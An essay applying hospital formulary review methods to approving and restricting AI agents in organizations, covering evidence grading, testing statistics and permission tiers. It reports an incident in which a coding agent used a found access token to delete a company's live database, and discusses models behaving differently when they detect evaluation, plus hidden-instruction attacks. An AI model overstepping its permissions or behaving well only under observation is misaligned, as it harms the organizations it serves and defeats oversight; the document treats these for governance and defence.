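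Ciccarello and colleagues rank randomized trials and meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies, above observational studies, case reports and expert consensus. Some hospitals give each piece of evidence a formal grade. Weaker evidence is still useful, particularly where nothing stronger exists. But a grade mostly reflects a study's design, and both aducanumab trials had a strong design, so the VA's reviewers could not use grades to decide which trial to believe.

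The reviewers then considered whether the benefit was large enough to matter. They cited research that puts the smallest meaningful change at one point for patients with mild impairment and two points for patients with mild Alzheimer's, well above the 0.39-point benefit. A threshold for one patient is only a rough guide to an average difference between groups, since some patients may gain more than the average. The reviewers also questioned amyloid as a surrogate, because it had fallen in both trials while patients had benefited in at most one. A later analysis, restricted to patients who could have received the full high dose, looked better for the drug. The reviewers included it but labeled it post hoc, so readers would know the group had been chosen after the trials ended.

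Scans showed brain swelling in 35 percent of patients on the high dose and 2.7 percent of those on placebo. About a quarter of the affected high-dose patients had symptoms. The reviewers added that these scans may have revealed who was getting the drug, which could have influenced the dementia ratings.

The document then compares aducanumab with the four Alzheimer's drugs already on the VA's list. Drugs of this kind improve scores on a common 30-point test of mental function by roughly 0.5 to 1 point, compared with 0.6 for aducanumab in its successful trial. Comparing separate trials is crude, but the FDA's approval leaves that comparison to the hospital. The reviewers recommend against aducanumab and set strict conditions for any doctor who uses it by exception.

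Manufacturers also prepare dossiers for hospitals. Ciccarello and colleagues are wary of the economic studies in them because their simplifying assumptions often don't hold at a particular hospital. They advise reviewers to substitute the hospital's own costs and to use its own prescribing and outcome records alongside published research.

### Four types of review

A full review takes a lot of work, so the ASHP guidelines describe four types of review for different occasions. Each has a plausible counterpart for agents.

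| Review | When a hospital uses it | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| New drug monograph | The FDA approves a relevant new drug; a shorter version will do if experts agree that it is equivalent to a listed one | First request for an agent; a shorter version for a near copy of an admitted configuration |
| Addendum to an earlier monograph | New data appear on safety, efficacy or cost, or a new dosage form comes out | New test results, an incident, or a request for another permission |
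| Therapeutic class review | At regular intervals, for all drugs of one kind, listed or not | All agents that do one job, such as summarizing documents |
| Expedited review | A new drug treats a disease that has no other treatment, or a serious safety concern arises | A security flaw in an admitted agent |

Organizations will be tempted to skip the class review, because no single request prompts it. Even drug programs can go years without one. In October 2021, *Drug Class Update with New Drug Evaluation* (Engen, 2021) reviewed aducanumab together with the other Alzheimer's drugs for Oregon's preferred drug list. The previous review of that class was in September 2015. Six years would be far too long for agents, since several better products could appear in that time and departments could end up paying for four agents that do the same job.

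Expedited review needs written criteria. Without them, managers will call every request urgent, and the committee will rush most of its reviews.

### Comparing costs

The VA's document contains no cost analysis, although Ciccarello and colleagues want a financial evaluation of every drug. For drugs that are equally safe and effective, they recommend *cost-minimization*, which means choosing the one with the lowest total cost, including staff time, monitoring and any extra days in the hospital. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) gives the drug's initial list price as $56,000 a year. Patients also needed an infusion every four weeks and repeated brain scans.

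Of all the expenses of an agent, buyers are most likely to forget the staff time spent checking its work. The imaginary bank team in the request form above expects about 40 summaries a week, and a banker will spend three minutes reading each draft, or about two hours a week. The analyst now does the whole job in two hours a week, so the agent would save no time and would move the work to a more expensive employee.

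When one option is better but more expensive, the appropriate method is *cost-effectiveness analysis*, which divides the extra cost by the extra benefit. Suppose one agent costs $20,000 a year and makes 60 serious errors, while another costs $35,000 and makes 10. The second costs $15,000 more and avoids 50 errors, or $300 for each error avoided. It is worth buying if an error costs the bank $2,000 to fix, but not if it costs $50.

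Hospitals seldom use this method for formulary decisions because it is complex and needs strong data. Ciccarello and colleagues add that there is no standard for how much a given improvement is worth. An agent committee will have the same trouble before admission, when it can only guess at the number of errors. It could do the calculation after a pilot.

### Refusing a drug that the regulator had approved

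Before aducanumab reached any hospital committee, Biogen stopped both trials of the drug in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure, then announced six months later that the prediction had been wrong, according to Heidebrink and Paulson. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted overwhelmingly against approval. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 through its accelerated pathway. That pathway does not require a drug to show clinical benefit first, according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

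Several large health systems then declined to use it. Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Massachusetts, announced after its pharmacy and therapeutics committee reviewed the drug that it would not provide it, but would reconsider if new data appeared. Reuters' *U.S. Veterans Health Administration turns down Biogen Alzheimer's drug* (2021) reported that the VA kept the drug off its national formulary because of the risk of serious side effects and a "lack of evidence of a positive impact on cognition". The trade publication BioPharma Dive reported that the Cleveland Clinic also refused, citing the safety and efficacy data, and that Mount Sinai in New York would not consider the drug until a federal investigation had found the approval sound.

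These hospitals read much the same trials as the FDA but applied a stricter standard, because they were deciding whether to give the drug to their own patients now, considering the other treatments they had. An independent group, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), came to a similar view after eight months of work. ICER (2021) judged the evidence insufficient to show that aducanumab slows cognitive decline, while it was clear that the drug could harm some patients. Heidebrink and Paulson report that even if the drug worked, ICER put a cost-effective price at $3,000 to $8,400 a year.

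A second review therefore lets an organization refuse a product when the first review's standard is too low for its purposes. The FDA's own advisers had already pointed out aducanumab's problems in public, so the case doesn't prove that hospital committees can find flaws that a regulator has missed. The hospitals' refusals also weren't the only thing that ended the drug's prospects. In April 2022 Medicare restricted coverage to patients in approved studies, and Biogen closed its own follow-up study the next month with 29 participants enrolled. Even at Cleveland Clinic, doctors could still prescribe the drug as long as the patient received the infusion somewhere else.

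For most AI agents, the only check before the organization's review is the developer's own decision to launch, so that review matters more than a hospital's review of a drug. Reviewers also have far less evidence to examine. The hospitals that rejected aducanumab could do so with confidence because they could inspect two large trials.

### What developers disclose about their agents

An agent's dossier should start with the developer's safety report, if there is one. Developers know how the agent works internally and can test for hazards that customers would struggle to look for. But they also choose which tests to run and which results to publish, so a committee should treat the report as it would a drug manufacturer's dossier.

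Many agents have no such report. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio, as they stood at the end of 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, eight of them about safety, evaluation and social impact. Of the 240 entries in those eight fields, 135 were empty because no public information existed. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no information about outside testing for 23 agents.

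The gaps were widest for business platforms, where they matter most for a formulary. These platforms, on which companies build agents for their own workflows, lacked 66 percent of the safety information, compared with 44 percent for chat assistants. Their vendors tended to offer security certificates instead. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. A data security certificate is useful, but it doesn't show how often an agent makes mistakes such as emailing the wrong client.

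Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself. Reports on the underlying model are more common, but Staufer and colleagues point out that dangerous behavior can also come from an agent's planning, tools and memory. The same objection applies to the benchmark scores that developers published for nine agents. A benchmark is a surrogate endpoint, and a high score on standard computer tasks may not predict good work on a bank's deals.

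Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers had made public and did not test the agents, so a developer with an empty field may have tested carefully in private. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A large customer may have more success asking for unpublished results under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor declines, the organization should record the refusal in its counterpart to the drug review document.

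Independent tests deserve more trust because the tester has less to gain from a good result. Staufer and colleagues found documented independent tests for only three agents: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Even a rigorous outside test covers only the configuration the tester used, which may have different tools and permissions from the one the organization is considering. A committee therefore can't simply rank evidence by study design, as hospitals do. A modest test of the exact configuration on the organization's own work may be more useful than an excellent test of a different one.

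### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals learned the value of local testing from a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the leading supplier of American hospital record systems, built it into its software, and hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations at their own institution. They measured how often it gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that the model scored 63 percent, while Epic claimed 76 to 83 percent in its fact sheet.

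In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic defined the onset of sepsis differently than the research team did. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The dispute was over that definition, not Epic's arithmetic. An organization that tests an agent can avoid a similar dispute by writing down what counts as a failure before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, if the agent's summary leaves out a lawsuit, for instance, the organization may call it a failure while the vendor calls it concise.

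Later studies found that the model's accuracy depended heavily on the hospital. It was less accurate at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports accuracy from 47 percent, which is worse than chance, to 83 percent across published validations.

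Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the fixed formula with a model that trains on local data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). The new version performed much better, scoring between 82 and 92 percent in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), a study of 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems. But its performance still varied a lot between institutions, and many of its alerts were false.

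A model can rank patients well and still raise mostly false alarms, because most patients don't have the disease. Suppose 5 of every 100 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80 percent of those patients and 10 percent of everyone else. It flags four patients with sepsis and nine or ten without it, so about 70 percent of its alerts are false. The same would happen with an agent that looks for fraud among thousands of honest invoices. Its dossier should include the number of false alarms staff would have to handle each week.

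The researchers who tested the second version still advise each hospital to validate it locally. An Epic spokesperson told the technology reporter Vaidya that the company gives its customers the same advice. But Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, note that most American hospitals use predictive models and only about two thirds check them for accuracy and half for bias.

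### Testing an agent on the organization's own work

Staff can check a sepsis model by comparing the one number it produces with what later happens to the patient. An agent takes a series of actions, so a tester who checks only the final result can miss a serious fault. This was the first finding of Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, who interviewed 18 experts from drug development, clinical research and AI computing about how to validate agents. They describe an agent that ranks hospitals as possible sites for a drug trial. It could read the trial's requirements correctly and find the right enrollment records, but if it lost the information about each hospital's current capacity when one component handed over to the next, the ranking would look sensible but mislead its users.

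The experts therefore wanted logs that let a reviewer see which sources an agent used and which tools it called. They also thought the amount of evidence should grow with the risk, which depends on how freely the agent acts, whether staff can undo its actions, how transparent it is and what its mistakes could do to patients. They did not think any single score was adequate. Drug committees would class these views as expert opinion, one of the weaker grades of evidence. Most members of the VITAL team also work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or the research company IQVIA, which have commercial reasons to want a workable route to approval. Still, the example of the trial sites is convincing on its own.

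Organizations can run three kinds of test themselves, in order of increasing risk.

A bank can test the deal-summary agent on past cases by giving it 300 deals from last year. Experienced bankers then grade its summaries and the analyst's without knowing who wrote which. The test costs little and harms nobody. Testers can also deliberately include awkward cases, such as a deal between two companies with nearly identical names.

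The main danger is that the test material contains the answer. If the deal folder still holds the analyst's finished talking points, the agent can copy them, so the bank has to restore each file to its state on the day the analyst started. The Michigan researchers took a similar precaution when they excluded sepsis model scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Hussein and colleagues describe a public medical imaging dataset in which 80 percent of the collapsed-lung cases already had a chest tube in place. A model trained on those images may learn to detect the tube, which doctors insert as treatment, and miss the untreated patients who need help.

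Testing an agent on past cases also can't show how people would have responded to it. If the agent would have emailed a client for a missing figure, nobody knows what the client would have replied. Next year's deals may also differ from last year's.

In a parallel run, the agent works on live cases while employees do the job as usual, and nobody acts on its output. Hussein and colleagues found this advice, under names such as silent monitoring and shadow deployment, in more than one of the governance frameworks they reviewed. A parallel run exposes the agent to current data, including missing fields and system outages. Because the agent and the analyst handle the same deals, the bank can compare them case by case. Drug researchers can seldom do this, since they usually can't give one patient both treatments at the same time.

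However, the bank must block the agent's real actions during the run, so it learns little about an agent whose later steps depend on earlier ones taking effect. It also can't learn how staff will treat the output. Bankers may skim a draft they know doesn't count, and they may stop reading drafts after relying on good ones for six months.

In a **limited pilot**, the agent does real work for a small team, with low spending limits and an easy way to switch it off. This is the only stage at which the bank can measure how long checking takes, how often staff override the agent and whether the finished work improves. The results will probably make the agent look better than it is, because pilot teams tend to be enthusiasts who know somebody is watching. A pilot is also far too small to reveal rare failures, so the organization has to look for those after admission.

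Past cases and a short pilot are probably enough for a read-only agent whose drafts a person checks. An agent that sends payments should go through all three. Burugupalli and colleagues suggest judging an agent's risk by what it could reach if a safeguard failed, which means looking at its account's permissions rather than its instructions.

### How many clean trials are enough

If an agent makes no mistakes in testing, how much this proves depends on the number of trials. If the agent fails a fraction *p* of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others, the chance of completing *n* tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p* this is close to *e*^(−*np*), which drops to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because an agent with a higher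 rate would have produced that record less than 5 percent of the time.

The last column below applies this to the bank team's 40 summaries a week.

| Clean trials | Failure rate is below about | Time needed at 40 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | Less than a week |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 7 to 8 weeks |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 75 weeks |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | More than 14 years |

If the agent fails once, the bank would need about 4,700 trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Testing on past cases is faster because an agent can work through thousands of them in a day, but a person has to grade results such as summaries. At five minutes each, grading 3,000 summaries takes 250 hours. Large tests take much less work when a computer can check the answer, such as whether a payment matches the invoice.

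The bank team doesn't need 3,000 trials, because a banker reads every draft. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the banker would have to catch roughly one bad draft every two or three weeks. But a committee would want much stronger evidence before letting an agent send money without review, and most teams would take too long to collect it.

Small failure rates also compound when an agent has to do several tasks in a row. An agent that succeeds at 90 percent of tasks completes eight in a row only 43 percent of the time. To complete eight in a row 90 percent of the time, it would have to succeed at nearly 99 percent of tasks. Buyers should also be skeptical of demonstrations, because an agent that fails one task in ten still has a 43 percent chance of completing a vendor's eight-task demonstration without a mistake.

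### When trials are not independent

Both calculations assume that the result of one task is unrelated to the result of the next, which is often false in an office. Suppose the 3,000 clean summaries cover 100 clients, with 30 summaries each, and the agent fails only when it can't read a client's file format. Each client's 30 summaries then test the same thing, so the bank has in effect run 100 trials and can claim only a failure rate below about 3 in 100. Running the same 300 deals ten times each has a similar flaw. It shows whether the agent is consistent, but still tests it on only 300 deals.

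Dependence between failures can also make a run of tasks more likely to succeed. If all of an agent's failures come from the one client in ten whose files it can't read, it will complete all eight tasks for each of the other nine. Its chance of a perfect run for a randomly chosen client is 90 percent, rather than the 43 percent expected if failures were independent. Test reports should therefore give the number of different clients, file formats and dates as well as the number of trials.

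The arithmetic also holds only if future tasks resemble the tests, and an attacker will deliberately create tasks that don't. Staufer and colleagues list reported security problems for eight of the 30 agents, many of which involve instructions hidden in web pages or documents. If one such message works on the bank's agent, the attacker can send it a thousand times. Trials on ordinary deals can't put a limit on this risk, however many the bank runs, so the dossier needs a separate test in which security staff try to make the agent misbehave. The trials also have to start again after a model update, because the old results no longer describe the agent in use.

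### Agents that recognize a test

Models can recognize some tests and behave differently in them. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated.

An agent may pick up clues that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that drug trials don't quite share. A drug has the same chemistry in a trial as on the ward. The people in a trial may behave differently once they know who is getting the drug, which is why the VA's reviewers worried about the brain scans, but researchers can deal with this by hiding the treatment from patients and doctors. Randomization and blind grading don't help with agents because they hide information only from the people involved.

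Whether an agent recognizes a test probably matters little for ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a table, which it will make either way. It matters more for conduct that the developer has trained the agent to avoid, such as getting around a permission or hiding an error. A clean record here may show only how the agent behaves when it detects an evaluation. If it detects every trial, running 3,000 instead of 30 would not solve this problem.

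Testers can make a test harder for an agent to detect by using real files and ordinary account names, and by leaving the word "test" out of the instructions. Parallel runs and pilots are better because the work is real, although an agent may notice that its emails never go out. Since none of these measures can rule out detection, the committee should put little weight on an agent's good behavior in tests when an action would do serious damage, and should not give the agent permission to take that action.

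## Setting the conditions of use

A committee can put a drug in a *restricted tier*, a listing that allows use only by certain people, in certain places, for certain purposes or after approval. This gives it an option between refusing the drug and letting every doctor prescribe it to anyone. The same option suits an agent that did well in some tests but raised doubts in others.

### Four ways to restrict a drug

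Ciccarello and colleagues describe four kinds of restriction. The committee can set criteria that a patient must meet before the pharmacy dispenses the drug, as the VA's reviewers did for aducanumab when doctors requested it by exception. Criteria also help during a shortage, when the hospital must save its stock for the patients who need it most. No criteria can cover every case, so the hospital also needs an exception process for patients who need the drug but don't meet them.

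Restriction by specialty limits who may order a drug. A hospital might let only oncologists order chemotherapy. Or it might let any doctor order a powerful antibiotic but require a specialist service to approve the order first, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that endanger other patients.

The committee can also limit a drug to certain places. Neuromuscular blockers paralyze muscles, including those used for breathing, so a hospital may keep them only in operating rooms and critical care areas, where staff have the skills and equipment to use them safely.

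Finally, the hospital can require approval from a medical director. This suits an expensive drug that the committee has reviewed and found to be of little or no use there, but that a doctor wants for a particular patient. A hospital that had turned down aducanumab could have handled a single request for it this way. The director can also approve a listed drug for a patient who doesn't meet its criteria.

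### How the ordering system enforces a restriction

A restriction that exists only in a policy document depends on busy doctors remembering it. Ciccarello and colleagues therefore want hospitals to build restrictions into the electronic record system, so that they appear when the doctor prescribes and again when the pharmacist verifies the order. The system can offer a prepared set of orders that contains only the recommended drugs, show an alert that the doctor can dismiss, or block the order outright.

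Building these rules takes time and care because a mistake in the system affects every order. Under the guidelines, the work should follow a standard process with deadlines, and the people who propose a drug policy should help the IT staff design and validate it.

An instruction works like an alert, which the agent can ignore, while removing the agent's access works like a block. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organizations to use access controls rather than instructions where they can, and to add monitoring or human review where they can't.

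Hospitals can enforce a restriction in one place because nearly every drug order passes through the same record system. But an AI agent may work through email, a file server and a payment system, each with its own permissions, so the organization has to set the restriction in all of them.

### The clozapine program

Some restrictions come from the regulator. For certain dangerous drugs, the FDA requires a *risk evaluation and mitigation strategy* (REMS), a program of safeguards beyond the warnings on the label. Ciccarello and colleagues advise the committee to check that the hospital can meet the program's requirements, and keep meeting them, before listing such a drug.

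Clozapine had one of these programs until 2025. Doctors prescribe it for schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, and The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin, notes that it is generally considered the most effective antipsychotic. But it can cause severe neutropenia, a fall in certain white blood cells that leaves patients open to fatal infections. The program, which the FDA started in 2015, required prescribers, pharmacies and patients to enroll. *FDA Makes Access to Clozapine Easier for Patients With Schizophrenia* reports that patients had weekly, biweekly or monthly blood tests, and that the results went into a database pharmacists could consult. Pharmacies could not dispense the drug without a reported result.

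In February 2025 the FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part, after what Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) calls a long advocacy effort. It formally removed the program on June 13. FDA (2025) explains that the agency had asked three questions:

- whether the risk of severe neutropenia had changed since it approved clozapine in 1989
- whether health professionals now knew more about the risk and the need for monitoring
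- how far they actually monitored patients' blood counts

The agency drew on studies covering 20 years of data and found that the risk remained, greatest in the first 18 weeks and never reaching zero. But it also found that prescribers understood the risk better than in 1989, and that medical training and guidelines covered it more widely. At a meeting in November 2024, the FDA's outside advisers agreed that blood tests should continue but saw no further need for the program's paperwork and training. Patients and caregivers said at the meeting that the program sometimes kept people from getting the drug.

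The FDA still recommends the blood tests, but a missing result no longer prevents the pharmacy from dispensing the drug. This was a reasonable tradeoff, because patients who take the drug have often run out of alternatives. But the FDA's notice gives no figure in answer to its third question, so it is hard to tell how many doctors will keep testing now that nobody checks.

An organization can ask the same questions about a restriction on an agent, and also ask how much it burdens the people who need the agent. It should be more cautious than the FDA when removing an approval step. Doctors can still order blood tests without the program, but often nobody checks an agent's actions once the approval step is gone. The organization could replace the step with an audit of a sample of actions. The committee should also give every restriction a review date when it lists the agent, so that staff don't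 need a long campaign to get an outdated one removed.

### From drug restrictions to conditions on an agent

A formulary's criteria for patients correspond to an agent's **permitted task**. The entry for the bank's deal-summary agent might allow summaries of open deals for internal meetings and nothing else. Criteria can also sort cases, so an agent might process invoices under $5,000 from existing suppliers and pass all others to a person. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, calls this a "standard-case" agent. Limits on tasks are the hardest to enforce. An access control can stop an agent from opening a database but can't determine why it opened one, so the organization has to rely partly on checking logs afterward.

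Just as a formulary limits some drugs to certain specialties, an organization can limit an agent to a list of **permitted users**. The bank might let only accountants use an agent that posts costs, because they are more likely than salespeople to notice when it posts one to the wrong account. IMDA adds that employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

A formulary's limits on where a drug may be used become limits on an agent's **permitted systems and data**. The entry lists the accounts, folders and databases the agent may reach, and specifies whether it works on live systems or a test copy. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires. For example, a coding assistant may not need to search the web if it already has the latest software documentation. These limits are the most dependable of the four because the organization can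 enforce them with ordinary access controls.

For agents, the equivalent of the medical director's approval is **human approval before certain actions**. IMDA suggests requiring it for actions that are irreversible or could create legal liability, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also suggests requiring it for unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The approver should see a short request that makes the risk clear, and might have to write down a reason before deciding on a high-risk action.

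Approval works badly when there are many requests. A medical director sees only a few unusual requests, but an agent could produce 300 a day. Checking them properly, at one minute each, would take five hours. IMDA warns that people come to trust a system that has been reliable, and recommends monitoring how quickly approvers respond and how often they overrule the system. Someone who approves 300 payments in 20 minutes has spent an average of four seconds on each and probably hasn't checked any of them.

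### Five tiers for agents

Writing conditions from scratch for every agent would take too long, so a committee needs standard sets. The tiers below are ordered by how hard an agent's actions are to undo and how far their effects extend.

| Tier | What the agent can do | Example | Standard conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read public or routine internal material and write drafts | Summarizes published company reports | Open to all staff |
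| 2 | Read confidential data and write drafts to one folder | The deal-summary agent | Named team; the agent's own account; no means of sending anything out; a person reads each draft |
| 3 | Change internal records that staff can restore | Reschedules internal meetings | Listed tasks only; a tested way to undo changes; regular audits of a sample |
| 4 | Take actions that reach outsiders or are hard to undo | Emails clients or pays invoices | Listed tasks only; spending and volume limits; a person approves each action |
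| 5 | Take actions that could do severe and lasting damage | Deletes live databases or changes security settings | The agent may only advise; its account lacks the permission to act |

An agent's tier depends on the most damaging action its account allows, so the deal-summary agent would move from tier 2 to tier 4 as soon as the bank let it email clients.

Other changes can justify a higher tier even if the agent gets no new permissions. IMDA's list of risk factors includes exposure to outside content that could carry hidden instructions, memory that keeps sensitive data between sessions, a vendor that reveals little about how its agent works, and several agents that hand work to one another. A higher volume of actions can also justify a higher tier, because mistakes become harder to fix. Staff can correct one wrongly moved meeting in a minute, but 10,000 moved overnight could take them weeks.

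An agent can move to a lower tier if the organization removes a permission or makes an action easier to undo. If the payment system held every payment for 24 hours and someone reviewed the list each morning, most mistakes would be recoverable, and the committee might move an invoice agent from tier 4 to tier 3. A good record alone should not lower the tier, since a payment is no easier to recover after a thousand correct ones. It could justify lighter conditions within the tier, such as requiring approval only for payments above $1,000.

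An action that staff can reverse may still do lasting damage. Dayos, an automation company that contributed a case study to IMDA's framework, scored each type of IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60 percent of requests alone, including password resets and requests for access. For another 30 percent, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. It doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, such as security changes. Dayos audits a sample of the automated requests biweekly and argues that errors in them do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. That is doubtful for access requests, because if the agent gives the wrong person access to a confidential folder, Dayos can withdraw the access, but the person may already have read the files.

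### The agent that deleted a company's database

On April 24, 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations and payments. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent was working on a task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes.

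The agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, stored on the user's machine. Abdelwahab, writing for the cloud provider Railway, says the agent used this token to delete the storage that held the live database. PocketOS founder Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the token was meant for managing web domains but carried authority over everything. The deletion also destroyed the backups, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

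Crane and Railway both had reputations to protect, but their accounts agree on the essentials. Railway's software treated the deletion command like any other command with a valid token. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Railway's admission that deletions ordered this way took effect immediately and could not be undone. Railway normally delayed deletions, but it did not delay those ordered this way until it changed its system after the incident.

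The task belonged in tier 3, because developers can rebuild a test copy, but the token put the agent in tier 5. A committee that reviewed only the intended task would have approved the agent for tier 3. The tier 5 condition, that the agent has no permission to delete live data, would have prevented the deletion if PocketOS had enforced it. To do that, the company would have had to run the agent on a separate machine or in an isolated environment with no passwords or tokens for the live system. Reviewers should look for credentials the agent could find, as well as those it has been given.

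Railway's change also helps customers who never review their agents. Because every deletion is delayed, staff can reverse the same mistake if they notice it in time.

### Two published lists

Most companies seem to keep their agents to simple tasks. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports a survey of 500 large organizations by the IT company Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60 percent said even their most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12 percent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Few organizations publish their rules, but two lists show how they might sort AI tools.

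The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Enterprise AI Solutions*, as it stood in November 2026, sorts tools by the sensitivity of the data they may handle. Staff must use Microsoft's Copilot products for confidential data, such as health records and student grades, but have a wider choice for public information. A separate class, "Approved With Restrictions", covers software limited to designated departments or subject to specific conditions, much as a formulary restricts some drugs by specialty or by criteria. The university also bans two meeting assistants, Otter.ai and Fireflies.ai, and names approved alternatives to each.

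The university's data levels don't distinguish between an agent that reads student grades and one that changes them. The university approves NebulaONE, its platform for building custom agents, for confidential data, but two agents on that platform could have very different permissions. Another rule addresses this problem more directly by barring individual users from connecting outside AI services to the university's Microsoft 365 system, because such a connection could give the service access to email, calendars and files. The university evaluates these connections before allowing any.

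As of August 2026, the *Approved AI Tools* list of Comagine Health, an American nonprofit health consultancy, separates everyday assistants from agents. Staff who want to build or run multi-step agents need an approved impact assessment and sign-offs. If an everyday program gains an unlisted AI feature, for example through a software update, staff must treat that feature as not yet approved.

Comagine Health's agentic class includes both Google's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, and coding agents that can change files. Requiring the same approval for both is cautious, but it may make staff wait for permission to use a fairly harmless research tool and leave reviewers less time for the agents that could do damage.

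### The US federal rules

US federal agencies follow the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It creates one restricted class, "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, health, safety or access to jobs and services. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it.

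An agency must test high-impact AI and assess its likely effects before deploying it. Someone who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, let people appeal decisions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, must report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and must recertify it every year. The agency publishes a summary. These are good rules for any exception, because an exception with a named owner and yearly renewal is less likely to become permanent by neglect.

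Federal agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses and moved four others out of active deployment. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among those that had not published updated inventories.

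Very few agencies used waivers, and some reclassified their systems instead. At one laboratory, the Department of Energy moved Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The change may have been correct, since an office assistant's output is often not the main basis for a decision. But Copilot Studio is a tool for building agents, and each agent's impact depends on what its builder connects it to. A committee should require written reasons from anyone who wants to lower an agent's tier.

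### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Version 1.5 followed in May, with feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it in June. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

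IMDA lists factors that affect how likely an agent is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, and leaves each organization to set its own tiers. The drug company MSD has five, based on factors such as the agent's permissions, its data and how much people oversee it. Agents in the lower tiers get a quick review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those in higher tiers undergo a review of their technical design and, where appropriate, testing. MSD is also building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and won't enable the higher tiers until that software is in place. By default, MSD confines agents that come inside a vendor's product to that product, because the vendor may not have tested them on other systems.

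Bank of Singapore sets tighter limits on agents that help staff establish where a client's wealth came from. The agents extract figures from documents and draft a memo, and a person validates the result. They can't start work on their own or make a decision. They would fit in tier 2.

These examples show that companies can run such schemes, but they come from the companies themselves and include few results. For instance, Dayos reports that replacing its old IT ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in license fees, but gives no error rate for its agent.

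### Using an agent for a task nobody reviewed

Doctors in the United States may prescribe an approved drug for a use the regulator has not reviewed, called off-label prescribing, but hospitals can set conditions. Ciccarello and colleagues want hospitals to base their guidelines for off-label uses on the current medical literature, as they do for approved uses. A doctor who wants to go beyond those guidelines should provide evidence that the drug is safe and effective for the new purpose.

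A banker who asks the deal-summary agent to summarize a lawsuit is doing something like off-label prescribing, since the bank tested the agent only on deals. However, a drug's label lists its approved uses, and a general-purpose agent usually comes with no such list. Until the organization writes its own, almost everything staff do with the agent is off-label. Comagine Health has started to do this by approving the AI assistant in Adobe Acrobat specifically for summarizing documents.

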